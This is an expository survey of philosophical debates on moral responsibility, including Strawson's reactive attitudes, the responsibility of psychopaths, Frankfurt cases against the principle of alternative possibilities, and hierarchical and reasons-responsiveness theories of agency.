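Strawson answered that the practice of holding people responsible, as a whole, neither needs nor allows a justification from outside. Within the practice, people can ask whether a particular excuse is good enough, or change what they count as an excuse. He compared the practice to induction, the habit of drawing conclusions about new cases from past experience. People did not choose this habit and could not give it up, although they can learn to reason more carefully.

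This comparison would not satisfy a man in prison. If he complains that his punishment is unfair, it is not enough for his judges to reply that they cannot help resenting him, because they could still refrain from punishing him.

Strawson has a better reply, because fairness is already one of the standards people use when they blame. They think it unfair, for example, to hold a small child to adult rules. Russell (2002), in *Responsibility Naturalized*, defends Hume's method on similar grounds, arguing that a philosopher should begin with the existing practice but may criticise it and suggest changes from within. On this view, a critic who thinks all blame unfair has to show that an excuse or exemption people already accept would cover everybody if they applied it consistently. Strawson thought he had ruled this out, but he had shown only that the most familiar excuses and exemptions do not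 cover everybody.

### Wallace on fair demands

R. Jay Wallace made fairness central in his 1994 book *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments*, which Russell describes as a repair to Strawson's theory. For Wallace, to hold someone responsible is to hold her to moral demands that one accepts, and to be susceptible to resentment, indignation or guilt when people violate them. She is responsible if it is fair to hold her to those demands. This requires that she have two powers:

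- the power to grasp and apply moral reasons
- the power to control her behaviour in the light of those reasons

This gives Strawson's exemptions a rationale. Small children have not yet developed these powers, and severe disorders can take them away. Most adults still have them when they behave badly, just as a fluent speaker who makes a grammar mistake still knows English. Even if determinism removed every alternative, people would keep these powers, so determinism gives no reason to exempt everyone.

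Wallace's theory is narrower than Strawson's. He connects the reactive attitudes to violations of obligations, which leaves no place for gratitude or praise. He also treats the attitudes of other cultures, such as those of the ancient Greeks, as at best analogous to responsibility. Russell objects that if the practice of holding people responsible belongs to one culture, Wallace can no longer defend it as simply part of human nature.

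Incompatibilists have a more basic objection, which is that a thief may be able to respond to moral reasons but may have no final control over how he uses that ability. They ask how it can be fair to blame him if events before his birth ensured that he would ignore the reasons against stealing. Russell doesn't think Wallace has a convincing answer. Someone who rejects PAP can reply that the objection assumes fairness requires alternatives. But many people who have never thought about PAP have a similar worry when they learn how a criminal grew up.

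### Robert Harris

Gary Watson wrote about this worry in 1987, using the real case of Robert Harris, a murderer whom California later executed. Harris's crime was brutal, and he had no ordinary excuse for it. People who hear about it are outraged, but when they learn that his childhood was also brutal, many feel some sympathy for him while still thinking he was cruel. As Russell describes Watson's view, they go back and forth between seeing him as a victimizer and as a victim.

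Strawson had listed people "peculiarly unfortunate" in their formative circumstances among those whom others tend to see objectively, but he did not explain why their past should matter. Harris's childhood explains how he came to have so much ill will, rather than showing that he had none. Watson suggested that blame is partly a way of addressing someone, which may have no point if that person cannot take in what he is told. This has the troubling consequence that someone might escape blame by being evil enough. *Moral responsibility and evil* describes a related paradox, starting from the observation that the worse a crime is, the more people want to blame the criminal and the more they doubt that he was sane and responsible.

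Watson was also troubled by luck. If determinism is true, it seems that anyone with Harris's nature and upbringing would have become as evil as he was. Thinking about this may make people less sure they are entitled to condemn him, so determinism seems to affect the reactive attitudes after all. Watson stopped short of concluding that nobody is responsible, and considered whether people might give up the desire for retribution but continue to make moral demands of one another, which would still differ from merely managing each other.

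His later distinction between attributability and accountability makes the conflict easier to understand. People can feel both outrage and sympathy without contradicting themselves, because Harris's childhood bears on his accountability, not on whether the cruelty was his. But the distinction does not determine how severely they may punish him.

### Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility

In *Responsibility from the Margins* (2015), David Shoemaker argued that "quality of will" covers three different things: a person's character, judgment and regard for others. Suppose a landlord evicts a sick tenant in winter. People may feel disdain for his mean character, question his judgment about what could justify the eviction, or feel angry at his lack of regard for the tenant's suffering.

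Shoemaker matched a kind of responsibility to each of these, as Russell explains. Attributability concerns character, and people respond to it with admiration or disdain. Answerability concerns judgment and makes it appropriate to demand a justification. Accountability concerns regard, and people respond to it with gratitude or anger. Someone may have one or two of these kinds without the rest, so the distinction is useful for thinking about people who do not fit Strawson's choice between resentment and management.

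### People without moral feeling

Psychopaths are the hardest of these people to classify. They feel little shame or remorse, but they are often intelligent and can explain the rules they break, so it is unclear whether others should blame them.

The argument for exempting them goes as follows:

1. To blame someone is to hold her to a moral demand.
2. It is fair to hold her to a demand only if she can understand it and act on it.
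3. A psychopath knows which acts other people call wrong and what they may do to him in return, but he cannot understand why other people's suffering should matter to him.
4. Therefore it is unfair to blame him.

Strawson would probably have accepted this conclusion, because he listed people who wholly lack a moral sense among those others tend to see objectively. Shoemaker accepted it for accountability, since he thought regard for others requires empathy. He still considered psychopaths responsible in the other two senses, because they have characters and can make judgments about reasons.

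The argument against exemption starts from Strawson's own idea that resentment responds to ill will. A psychopath who tortures somebody for fun knows that his victim is in pain and wants him to stop. He goes on because the pain doesn't matter to him, or because he enjoys it. His contempt is as real as anyone else's, and his victim seems to have as much reason to resent it. Attributionists can accept this argument, since the contempt is attributable to him. Levy's general objection to attributionism is that it does not require people to know enough about what they are doing. Whether the objection applies here depends on what the psychopath knows. If he knows that he is causing pain but cannot grasp that this is a reason to stop, his indifference may not be contempt in the usual sense.

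Russell (2004), in *Responsibility and the Condition of Moral Sense*, holds that a responsible agent must be able to feel and understand moral sentiments, which helps explain why psychopaths are different. Wallace did not require this, so on his theory someone could be responsible but unable to hold herself or anyone else responsible.

Russell compares two imaginary people. Jill cannot feel fear. She can recognise and describe danger, but it doesn't catch her attention or move her as it does other people. Jack cannot feel guilt, resentment or indignation. He can follow moral rules and predict what will happen if he breaks them, but other people's blame matters to him only because of how they may treat him. He can imitate remorse but cannot come to share the feelings behind their blame. Most people learn moral rules as children partly by having these feelings when someone breaks them, and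 the feelings help them continue to notice moral reasons as adults. Jack lacks this help, so Russell thinks his ability to recognise and act on moral reasons is seriously impaired. He concludes that it would be unfair to treat Jack as fully responsible, but also wrong to treat him like an infant or an animal.

This comparison supports reduced responsibility better than complete exemption. If Jill knows a road is dangerous and drives too fast anyway, she is still reckless, even if fear would have made it easier to slow down. Similarly, Jack may understand enough to be partly to blame when he hurts somebody. Russell's argument also depends on how humans develop, so it does not rule out that another kind of agent, perhaps an artificial one, could understand moral reasons without moral feelings.

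Psychopaths probably differ in how well they understand why others matter, and they may be accountable to different degrees. If someone really cannot understand this, the case for exempting him from accountability seems stronger than the case against it. His victim's anger is understandable, but it expresses a demand that he cannot recognise as a reason. People can still judge him to be cruel, or lock him up to protect themselves. Strawson noticed that offenders who feel guilty are often ready to accept punishment as their due, whereas a psychopath can accept a prison sentence only as a consequence of getting caught.

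## Frankfurt's case of 1969 and the dispute over it

Strawson could explain the familiar excuses without the principle of alternative possibilities (PAP). But someone might accept his explanation and still think that having no alternative is also an excuse. In 1969 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt tried to show that it is not, using a counterexample in which a man seems fully to blame for something he could not have avoided. Philosophers have argued about the example ever since.

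### Locke's room and Luther's conscience

In 1689 John Locke imagined a man who wakes up in a room with someone he has longed to see. People carried him there while he slept and locked the door, but he doesn't know this and is glad to stay. Locke thought he stays voluntarily, even though he cannot leave.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this example is a weak counterexample to PAP, because staying in the room is different from deciding to stay. The man could not help staying, but it is doubtful that he deserves praise or blame for that. He may deserve praise or blame for deciding to stay, but he could have decided to leave and then found the door locked. A defender of PAP can say the same about the woman who stays in a locked room to avoid helping her neighbour. A better counterexample would have to rule out other decisions as well as other movements.

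Luther's refusal to recant looks like such a case if his conscience left him unable to decide anything else. Defenders of PAP answer by pointing to the earlier choices that formed his character, a reply that philosophers call tracing. But responsibility also requires knowledge. If Luther's early choices are to explain why he deserves credit years later, it seems he must have known roughly what sort of man they would make him, and people often don't know this. A shy girl might join a debating club to make friends and become, twenty years later, a lawyer who cannot stop herself from humiliating witnesses. Many would blame her for it, though she couldn't have foreseen it when she joined.

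Luther is still a poor counterexample, because his responsibility can be traced to choices he made earlier. Frankfurt's case therefore concerns a decision for which the person is directly responsible, if he is responsible at all.

### Black and Jones

Frankfurt began with coercion because it seems to support PAP strongly. When a bully threatens Kurt to get him to steal, the threat both makes him steal and leaves him no alternative. To find out which of these excuses Kurt, Frankfurt looked for cases in which something leaves a person no alternative but does not make him act.

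Suppose Jones decides for his own reasons to do something, then somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does exactly that, and he does it. Frankfurt thought Jones's responsibility depends on what moved him. If Jones is so stubborn that no threat could have changed his mind, he is as responsible as he would have been without one. If he is so terrified that he forgets his decision and acts only from fear, he is not responsible for the act, though he may be responsible for his earlier decision. Jones may also be a sensible man who takes the threat seriously. The threat would have been enough to make him act, but he acts only on his original reasons. Frankfurt thought the sensible Jones is also as responsible as if nobody had threatened him.

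If that is right, coercion excuses people only when it explains what they did, and so it gives PAP no support. The sensible Jones may even look like a counterexample to PAP. But a defender can say that he did have an alternative, because he could have defied the threat and taken the penalty. Frankfurt therefore replaced the threat with something nobody could defy. He did not specify the action, but later writers often make it a killing, and then the case goes like this:

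1. Black wants Jones to kill Smith, but he would rather not show his hand unless he has to.
2. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, and watches for a sign that Jones will decide against it.
3. If Black sees that sign, he will make Jones decide to kill Smith and then do it, perhaps by acting directly on his brain.
4. Jones, who knows nothing about Black, decides for his own reasons to kill Smith, and does so. Black never does anything.

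Jones could not have avoided killing Smith, or even deciding to kill him, yet he seems just as much to blame as if Black had not been involved. In a Frankfurt case like this one, someone acts for her own reasons, but a device or person that never intervenes would have made her do the same thing if she had not done it herself. Frankfurt acknowledged that Robert Nozick had used a similar example in earlier lectures. Frankfurt let readers choose Black's method, so Black is ready to do whatever they think would remove Jones's ability to do otherwise. A machine or a natural force could take Black's place.

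Frankfurt argued that Black's presence does not explain why Jones killed Smith. Without Black, Jones would have killed Smith in the same way and for the same reasons, so mentioning Black would not help his defence. People often accept "I couldn't have done otherwise" as an excuse, but Frankfurt thought this is because they assume it explains why the person acted. Jones would mislead them if he said it, knowing that he had wanted Smith dead all along.

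### The principle Frankfurt proposed instead

One way to repair PAP is to say that a person is not responsible for what he did if he did it *because* he could not have done otherwise. This allows people to blame Jones, since he did not act because of Black. But Frankfurt rejected this version on the grounds that, if determinism is true and rules out alternatives, the causes that lead people to act also leave them no alternative, and the repaired principle would excuse everyone.

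Frankfurt proposed that a person is not responsible for an action if he did it "only because he could not have done otherwise." He meant, roughly, that this does not cover a person who acted because he really wanted to. Jones may kill Smith for that reason even in a deterministic world, and then the principle does not excuse him.

Frankfurt gave no argument for this proposal, and it is less secure than his attack on PAP. If determinism is true, events before Jones was born also determined what he wanted, and an incompatibilist will ask why acting on that want makes him responsible. To answer, Frankfurt needed an account of which desires are a person's own, and he offered one in 1971.

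### Whether the case is too strange

Some philosophers object that people developed their ideas about blame in ordinary life, where nobody like Black exists. They suggest limiting PAP to ordinary circumstances, or say it never applied to any others.

Some Frankfurt cases are fairly ordinary. Frankfurt later described a man who takes a drug because he expects to enjoy it, without knowing that he is already addicted. If he had not chosen to take it, a craving would have forced him to, but the craving never arises. In another example, a learner driver, Sally, steers right in a car with dual controls. Her instructor wants her to go right and would have turned the car himself if she had started to go anywhere else. For people who believe in a God who knows the future, such cases may be everywhere. If God knew long ago that Kurt would steal John's lunch, it seems that Kurt could not have refrained,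 but God's knowledge did not make him steal.

Limiting PAP also means giving up the part of it that Frankfurt wanted to refute, the claim that alternatives are what make people responsible. If Jones is responsible without an alternative, then alternatives may usually accompany responsibility, but they are not the source of it.

### General abilities

A person can have what philosophers call a general ability to do something, even when circumstances prevent them from doing it. Tim, who is healthy and knows how to drive, has the general ability to drive even when he is lost in the wilderness, miles from any car. Similarly, Black leaves Jones's general abilities alone, so Jones still has the general ability to decide against killing. Several philosophers, including Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara, think this sort of ability is enough for responsibility. If they are right, Jones's case is consistent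 with PAP.

Their reply suits compatibilists particularly well. A silent person keeps the ability to speak, whether or not earlier events determined her silence. So a compatibilist can accept PAP and deny that determinism takes away the ability it requires. Vihvelin, a compatibilist, argues in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* (2000) that Frankfurt's way of defending compatibilism is bad, and that his stories should not change the mind of anyone who starts out believing PAP.

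But this reading of PAP leaves out an excuse that most people accept. If Tim's companion is badly hurt, nobody will blame Tim for not driving him to a hospital. Tim still has the general ability to drive, but he is excused because he cannot use it here. Defenders of PAP usually had in mind the more demanding ability to act in the circumstances, and Black takes that ability away from Jones. The general-ability reply may save a version of PAP, but incompatibilists cannot use that version to show that determinism rules out responsibility.

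### Flickers of freedom

Other defenders of PAP say that Jones does have an alternative, because he could at least have shown the sign Black is waiting for. John Martin Fischer, who thinks PAP is false, called these small alternatives "flickers of freedom."

Frankfurt suggested that the sign might be a twitch in Jones's face. Being able to twitch is hardly the kind of freedom that could make Jones responsible for murder, because a twitch is involuntary and comes before the decision for which people blame him. More generally, an alternative must be significant enough to help explain responsibility, and philosophers call such an alternative robust. When Kurt stole John's lunch, he could have sat down and whistled instead, but if this never crossed his mind, it doesn't help explain why he is to blame. In *The Robustness Requirement on Alternative Possibilities*, Cyr says that Fischer's version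 of this requirement has two parts. The alternative must help to ground the person's responsibility for what she actually did, and it can do so only if she would have acted freely in taking it.

A more promising flicker is that Jones decided to kill Smith on his own, without Black forcing him. If Black had stepped in, Jones would still have decided to kill Smith, but not on his own. Marjory Naylor argued in 1984 that Jones is responsible for deciding on his own, and that he could have avoided doing so. Fischer replied that if Black had taken control, Jones would not have freely done or refrained from anything.

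Justin Capes and Philip Swenson, whose argument Cyr recounts, answer that people can freely fail to do something without choosing to fail. Suppose Marla is still wondering whether to go to a party, and nobody has forced her to hold back. At that moment, she freely omits to decide to go. Capes and Swenson say that Jones could likewise have freely omitted to decide on his own to kill Smith. Black would then have forced the decision on him, but that intervention would have resulted from Jones's omission, not caused it.

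Robinson (2019), in *Robust Flickers of Freedom*, also argues that an omission can be a robust alternative even if the person didn't intend it. A man at a bus stop can miss his bus by deciding not to board it or by simply not deciding to board, and both are under his control. Robinson concludes that no Frankfurt case could give good grounds for rejecting PAP, because it is impossible to guarantee that someone will decide without being forced to.

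Capes and Swenson think that Jones is to blame only for deciding on his own to kill Smith, not for deciding to kill him. This sounds strange, because people blame Jones for deciding to kill a man. Robinson avoids this by saying that Jones is responsible for both, and that his responsibility for the decision derives from his responsibility for making it on his own.

Cyr objects that Jones does not know about Black. Marla knows that she might go or not go, and the man at the bus stop knows that he might miss his bus, but Jones does not know that his options are to decide on his own or to have a device cause his decision. Cyr concludes that Jones would not be responsible for omitting to decide on his own, and he denies that the omission would be free. A defender can reply that Jones knows he could hesitate. If he had hesitated because killing Smith seemed wrong, he would have been mistaken about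 what would happen next but not about what he was doing, and he would have deserved credit for hesitating.

Stump (1999), in *Alternative Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, objects to this strategy at an earlier step. She says it treats doing something on one's own as an action in itself. She thinks this is either a confusion or, if it makes sense, something a critic can use to build a Frankfurt case with no flicker.

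### A case in which nobody else does the forcing

Stockdale (2022), in *Moral Responsibility, Alternative Possibilities, and Acting on One’s Own*, tried to build a case in which the agent cannot avoid deciding on his own. Gary is so forgetful that he may miss his wedding anniversary, but he is remarkably good at controlling his own mind. In the morning he starts a process in his brain that will make him decide, at a set time that evening, to take his wife to dinner, unless he reaches that decision by ordinary thinking. He goes to work and forgets the plan and the process. Later he remembers the anniversary, thinks about what to do, and decides at the set time to take her to dinner, so the process never has any effect.

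Gary started the process himself, so if it had caused his decision, nobody else would have forced him to make it. Stockdale therefore says that Gary would have decided on his own either way. If so, the case does not contain the flicker that Robinson and the others rely on.

The argument depends on what "on his own" means. Stockdale takes it to mean that no other person or outside force made Gary decide. Robinson takes it to mean that nothing forced or interfered with the decision in the way Black's device would have. Robinson's meaning seems closer to what matters for blame and praise. Suppose a man who is afraid of dentists asks his brother to carry him into the surgery if he loses his nerve. If the brother has to carry him, the man does not walk in on his own, though he deserves some credit for arranging this. Gary's case looks similar. If the process had made the decision for him, he would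 have deserved credit mainly for starting it that morning, when he had alternatives.

Even if Robinson is right that the flicker cannot be removed, it may not explain why Jones is to blame. It would be odd to tell Jones that he is guilty because he might have made Black force him to kill Smith. Saying that he might have hesitated is less odd, but this matters mainly because hesitation would have shown some reluctance to kill, and Jones showed none. A critic of PAP can say that Jones's actual motives already account for the blame.

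### The dilemma about Black's sign

Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet developed an objection about how Black can know what Jones will do. Suppose Jones's face always twitches when he is about to decide against a killing, and never when he is about to decide in favour. Black sees no twitch, so he leaves Jones alone. The objection is a dilemma about whether the state Black observes determines Jones's decision.

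- **If it does,** something before the decision made it inevitable. An incompatibilist who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will not agree that Jones is to blame, and to insist that he is would beg the question.
- **If it does not,** Jones can still change his mind after Black has decided to leave him alone. He can decide to spare Smith, which is an ordinary alternative and much more than a flicker.

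Either way, the example does not describe someone who is responsible despite having no alternatives at all. Robinson points out that only incompatibilists can use this dilemma to defend PAP, since compatibilists accept that people can be blamed for decisions that had determining causes.

Frankfurt had partly anticipated this dilemma in a footnote, but the footnote does not avoid it. He wrote that making a decision has earlier and later phases, and that the earlier phases cause the later ones but need not have been determined by anything before them. He also said that the earlier phases are not part of the decision. If they determine the decision, it depends on something Jones may not have controlled. If they only make it likely, Jones can still decide otherwise.

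### Fischer's answer

In *The Frankfurt-Style Cases* (2012), Fischer accepts that determinism may be true in the example and argues in two steps. In his version, Jones is about to vote. If he raises his left eyebrow, he will choose the Democrat, and if he raises his right, the Republican. Black wants him to vote for the Democrat and has put a chip in his brain to ensure it. Jones raises his left eyebrow, and Black has no need to intervene, because he knows that determinism is true and that the vote for the Democrat will follow. If Jones had raised his right eyebrow, the chip would have made him choose the Democrat anyway.

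Fischer first asks readers to agree only that if Jones is not responsible, this is not because he lacks an alternative. Black helps to remove Jones's alternatives but seems irrelevant to whether Jones is responsible. In the second step, Fischer argues that determinism does not threaten responsibility in any other way.

The first step avoids begging the question, but it may show less than Fischer needs. An incompatibilist can say that if determinism is true, Jones had no alternative even before Black arrived. Black's presence then makes no difference to Jones's responsibility, because there was no alternative left for Black to remove. It does not follow that the loss of alternatives to determinism made no difference. Fischer says he makes no assumption about whether determinism rules out alternatives, which is fair, but his opponents think it does, and their view explains why Black is irrelevant.

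### Cases without a determining sign

Other critics of PAP have built examples in which nothing determines the decision, but the person still has no significant alternative.

In a 1998 example by Alfred Mele and David Robb, Bob is thinking about whether to steal Ann's car. An hour before he makes up his mind, Black starts a process in Bob's brain that will make him decide to steal the car at a set time, unless he decides on his own to steal it at exactly that time. The process does not affect Bob's thinking or depend on any sign of what he will decide. At the set time, Bob decides on his own to steal the car, and nothing determined that he would.

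Widerker questioned whether this is coherent, because Bob's own decision has to prevent a process from producing a decision at the same instant. Another problem is that Black must prevent Bob from making any other decision at that instant, such as deciding to leave the car alone. Kane, Derk Pereboom and Laura Ekstrom have argued that once every other decision is impossible, Bob's decision looks determined after all.

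David Hunt's example of blocked pathways is simpler. Earlier events in Jones's brain do not determine his decision, but something has blocked every pathway that would have led to a different one. Jones never reaches any of these blocks, like a man who walks straight down a corridor without noticing that the doors on either side are locked.

The objection is again that this seems to be determinism, since the state of Jones's brain and the blocks together allow only one decision. Whether it is depends on the definition. Stoody (2015), in *Defending Frankfurt*, borrows Pereboom's distinction between two definitions of determinism. One requires that earlier conditions and the laws of nature entail what happens, and the other requires that earlier conditions produce it. The blocks may entail Jones's decision, but they do not produce it, just as locked doors do not push a man down a corridor. An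 incompatibilist who thinks determinism threatens responsibility because it lets the past produce people's decisions has less reason to object to Hunt's example. One who thinks so because determinism leaves only one possible future has as much reason as before, but that view is close to assuming PAP.

Stoody thinks that examples with every pathway blocked succeed. He argues against the claim that people are responsible partly *because* they could have done otherwise. If that claim is false, he says, there is little reason to believe PAP, even though PAP might still be true.

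In Pereboom's example, Joe is inclined to claim an illegal tax deduction, and only a strong moral reason could change his mind. Such a reason might occur to him at any moment, but it might not, and even if it did, he might ignore it. A neuroscientist has put a device in Joe's brain that will make him choose to evade his taxes if a moral reason occurs to him with enough force. None does, and Joe evades his taxes while the device does nothing.

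This case avoids the dilemma quite well. Joe cannot decide to pay unless he first has a strong moral reason in mind, and having one would set off the device. But his failure to think of one does not determine that he will cheat, because he could still have thought of one a moment later.

Joe's alternative is therefore to take morality more seriously, and a defender of PAP may say that this is enough. People blame a man for never considering whether what he is doing is wrong, and if Joe could have made himself consider it, his guilt may trace back to that failure. Pereboom's supporters can reply that considering the question would not have been a decision to pay, and that Joe had no idea it would activate the device and so free him from blame. This reply is stronger if moral reasons come to Joe unbidden than if he can call them to mind whenever he likes. Robinson would add that even here,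 Joe could have failed to decide on his own.

Fischer thinks examples like Pereboom's are the most promising way to show that PAP is false without assuming determinism. They still leave an alternative, but it is much less like an ordinary choice between paying and cheating.

### Consequences and omissions

Even if PAP is false for actions, a similar principle may be true for failures to act. In an example by Peter van Inwagen, a man sees someone being beaten outside his house and decides not to bother calling the police. Unknown to him, every telephone in the city is out of order. He may be to blame for not trying to call, but apparently not for failing to call, since he could not have called.

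Fischer and Mark Ravizza concluded in 1991 that people can be responsible for an unavoidable action but not for an unavoidable omission. A person can guide what she does without having an alternative, but when she omits to act, she seems to have nothing to guide. Fischer and Ravizza later gave up this view. One reason to doubt it is the case of Luke, a lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown and does not try to help because he does not care. If he had even considered helping, a hidden fear would have paralysed him, but the fear never arises. He seems blameworthy for not trying, though he could not have tried.

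Van Inwagen's example and the case of Luke can be reconciled if people are mainly to blame for what they do or fail to do in their own minds. The man at the window could have decided to call, and his decision not to bother was bad whether or not the telephones worked. Luke could not even have decided to help, but his indifference was just as bad.

Philosophers also dispute responsibility for consequences. Van Inwagen argued that a person is responsible for a result only if she could have prevented it. William Rowe disagreed, and imagined someone who throws a switch that sends a train onto a track where a dog is tied. A man standing nearby would have thrown the switch if she had not, so she could not have prevented the dog's death. Rowe still holds her responsible for it because she caused it. Many would agree with him, again because of what she actually did.

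### What the case does for compatibilism

If PAP is false, the traditional argument that determinism rules out responsibility fails. But Black does not interfere while Jones decides, whereas if determinism is true, earlier events produce every part of Jones's decision. An incompatibilist can therefore accept Frankfurt's verdict on Jones and still say that determinism takes away responsibility by affecting how people actually come to act.

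Levy, in *Why Frankfurt-style cases don't help (much)*, accepts that the cases show people can be responsible without alternatives. But he argues that people can be responsible only if they have certain powers, and that arguably nobody could have those powers if determinism were true. If he is right, a compatibilist who has refuted PAP still has to show that responsibility requires no power that determinism would remove. Many compatibilists have tried to show this, for example with Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control.

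Levy's argument shows that Frankfurt cases cannot establish compatibilism by themselves. But if Frankfurt is right, incompatibilists can no longer simply point out that a determined agent has no alternative. They have to explain what else about a determined decision rules out responsibility, which is harder.

One attempt is van Inwagen's Direct Argument, which does not mention alternatives:

1. If determinism is true, whatever Kurt does is an inevitable consequence of the distant past and the laws of nature, and he is not responsible for either.
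2. If a person is not responsible for something, she is not responsible for its inevitable consequences.
3. Therefore, if determinism is true, Kurt is not responsible for stealing John's lunch.

Frankfurt cases seem to refute step 2. Jones is not responsible for Black's presence, and Black's presence makes it inevitable that Jones will decide to kill Smith, but Jones still seems responsible for the decision. An incompatibilist can save the argument by limiting step 2 to things that actually bring about their consequences, since Black's presence does not bring about Jones's decision. But a compatibilist is likely to find this version of step 2 much less obvious, because it is close to the claim in dispute.

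### Asking people who are not philosophers

Frankfurt relied on his readers to agree that Jones is to blame. People who have never studied philosophy might disagree, and one way to find out would be to ask them. If most of them blamed Jones, that would be evidence against the claim that PAP is part of common sense, but weaker evidence that PAP is false. Some of them might not believe that Jones had no alternative, however clearly they were told so. Others might blame him for acting on his own, which is what Robinson thinks he is directly responsible for. The dilemma about Black's sign also depends on whether a state in Jones's brain determines his decision, which most people would not think to ask about.

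### Where the dispute stands

Philosophers still disagree. Stoody thinks it is time to give up the principle of alternative possibilities, while Robinson thinks Frankfurt cases could not in principle refute it. Fischer reported in 2012 that some journals had stopped accepting articles on the subject.

Fischer admits that nobody has produced a case in which the agent clearly has no alternative at all and is also clearly responsible. He calls this a dialectical stalemate. Defenders of PAP can appeal to any flicker of an alternative that an example leaves, and incompatibilists can object that an example leaving none assumes determinism. But Fischer thinks it is unreasonable to expect an example to settle the matter by itself. If Jones is responsible when his only alternative is a slight one that seems to contribute nothing, he would plausibly also be responsible without it.

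Fischer also suggests why PAP has seemed so obvious. People who act freely are nearly always free to do something else, so it is easy to confuse acting freely with having an alternative. If PAP is false, this would explain why people believe it. But it cannot show that PAP is false, since defenders can reply that the two go together because acting freely requires an alternative.

Frankfurt's argument works better as an objection to PAP's explanation of blame than as a proof that responsible people could lack every alternative. It is hard to believe that discovering Black and his device would make Jones innocent, or that Jones's guilt depends on whether he might have twitched. Defenders of PAP have had to look for the relevant alternative closer and closer to Jones's decision, and the best one they have found is that he might have hesitated. But the case helps much less in deciding what people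 could deserve if the past had produced their reasons as well as their actions, because Black did not give Jones his reasons for killing Smith.

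## Theories that look at how the action came about, from 1971

If Jones is to blame for killing Smith even though he had no alternative, this must be because of how he actually came to do it. But people do not blame a man who kills under hypnosis, so philosophers who reject the principle of alternative possibilities (PAP) have to say what makes Jones different without appealing to anything else he could have done.

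### Acting on a desire one wants

Frankfurt's own answer, in his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, depends on desires about desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a person's will is the first-order desire that actually moves her to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats his example of a psychotherapist who wants to feel a craving for narcotics so that he can understand a patient. He doesn't want to take the drug, so he doesn't want the craving to become his will. A dieter who wants her concern for health to win out over her taste for sugar does want that concern to become her will. Frankfurt called a desire like hers, for a certain first-order desire to become one's will, a second-order volition.

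Frankfurt thought that only a creature with second-order volitions is a person. He called the others wantons. They include animals and small children, who have desires but do not care which desire they act on.

Frankfurt then compared three addicts, none of whom can resist the drug:

- The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. When he gives in, he can say that a force other than his own moved him.
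- The wanton addict takes the drug without caring which of his desires moves him.
- The willing addict is delighted to be addicted and wants the craving to move him.

According to a course page from Pomona College, Frankfurt denied that the willing addict has freedom of the will, because the craving would have moved him whether or not he wanted it to. But the addict does take the drug "freely and of his own free will", since he acts on the will he wants to have, and Frankfurt thought that was enough for responsibility.

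The addict's case is harder than Jones's because Black does nothing while Jones decides, whereas the addict's craving both removes his alternatives and moves him to take the drug. An incompatibilist can therefore blame Jones but excuse the addict. Frankfurt would answer that the addict took the drug not only because he had to, but also because he wanted the craving to move him.

### Whose desire the higher one is

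Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order volition is only another desire. The dieter might come to wish she cared less about her diet, and her second-order volition would then seem as foreign to her as the taste for sugar did. If she needs a third-order desire to settle which desire she sides with, she may be in conflict about that desire too, and so on without end.

Frankfurt had seen the difficulty. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, he wrote that when a person identifies herself decisively with a first-order desire, her decision "resounds" through all the higher levels. Watson thought this was arbitrary, because "decisive" seemed to mean only that nobody may ask about the next level. Peeters reports in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later admitted his notion of decisive commitment was "terribly obscure".

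According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism*, Frankfurt revised his account in 1987 to require that no other desire oppose the person's higher-order volition, and that she judge that more thought would not change her mind. This ends the regress without adding another desire. But an addict who has given up the struggle also meets these conditions, and he seems resigned to his will rather than committed to it. In 1994 Frankfurt added that the person must be active in identifying with her will, so that she is wholehearted about it. This excludes the resigned addict, but it is hard to say what "active" means here other than that the attitude is really the person's own, which is what Frankfurt was trying to explain.

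Watson suggested looking at what a person judges to be good instead of what she wants to want. On his view, she acts freely when her motives agree with her values. David Velleman replied in 1992 that we can also ask whether a person's values are her own. A man brought up to think dancing sinful may still judge it wrong but feel that the judgment is really his parents'. Michael Bratman has since proposed that a person's long-term policies, such as working after dinner, determine where she stands, because they connect her life over time and such connections are part of what makes her the same person from one year to the next. This at least explains why policies should count for more than passing desires.

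All these theories have trouble with ordinary weakness of will. Suppose nobody bullies Kurt, but he steals John's lunch because he is hungry, while wishing he were more honest. He acts against his second-order volition, his values and his policies. If responsibility required harmony with any of these, he would have the same excuse as the unwilling addict, but most people would blame him. The obvious difference is that Kurt could control himself and the addict could not. A critic of PAP can say this only if there is a kind of control that does not require alternatives.

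### Guidance control

Fischer and Mark Ravizza described such control in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control* and called it guidance control. They distinguished it from regulative control, which a person has over an action only if she could also have done something else. Sally, the learner driver in the car with dual controls, lacks regulative control over where the car goes, because her instructor would have turned it right if she hadn't. But she has guidance control, because she steers it to the right herself. Fischer and Ravizza thought responsibility requires no more control than this.

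In their analysis, a person has guidance control over an action if it comes from a mechanism that is her own and is moderately responsive to reasons. They used "mechanism" to mean whatever features of the person actually produced the action. This is usually ordinary deliberation, but it might be an irresistible craving.

The word "moderately" rules out two requirements, one too strict and one too weak. If the mechanism had to act on every sufficient reason, nobody who knowingly does wrong would be responsible, since she ignores a sufficient reason not to do it. But if it had to respond to only one reason, someone could meet the requirement and still handle reasons in an insane way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Matilda, who is enjoying a waltz and would stop for exactly $1,000, which she needs, but not for $1,001 or any other sum.

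Fischer and Ravizza therefore set different standards for recognising reasons, which they called receptivity, and for acting on them, which they called reactivity:

- Regular receptivity: across a range of other circumstances in which there is sufficient reason to act differently, the same kind of mechanism would recognise such reasons. The reasons it recognises must form an understandable pattern and include some moral ones.
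- Weak reactivity: in at least one of those circumstances, the same kind of mechanism would lead the person to act differently for that reason.

Michael McKenna recounts that, to make sure the pattern is not bizarre, they imagined a sane and reasonable outsider interviewing the person about what she would count as a reason. A more sensible Matilda would pass. She would stop dancing for $1,000 or more, but after hearing that her mother had been badly hurt, she might keep dancing while saying that she ought to go and help. She recognises that reason but fails to act on it, which makes her selfish but not incapable of control.

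If a psychopath cannot see other people's suffering as a reason, his mechanism may recognise no moral reasons at all. Under the receptivity standard, he would then lack guidance control, however cleverly he plans.

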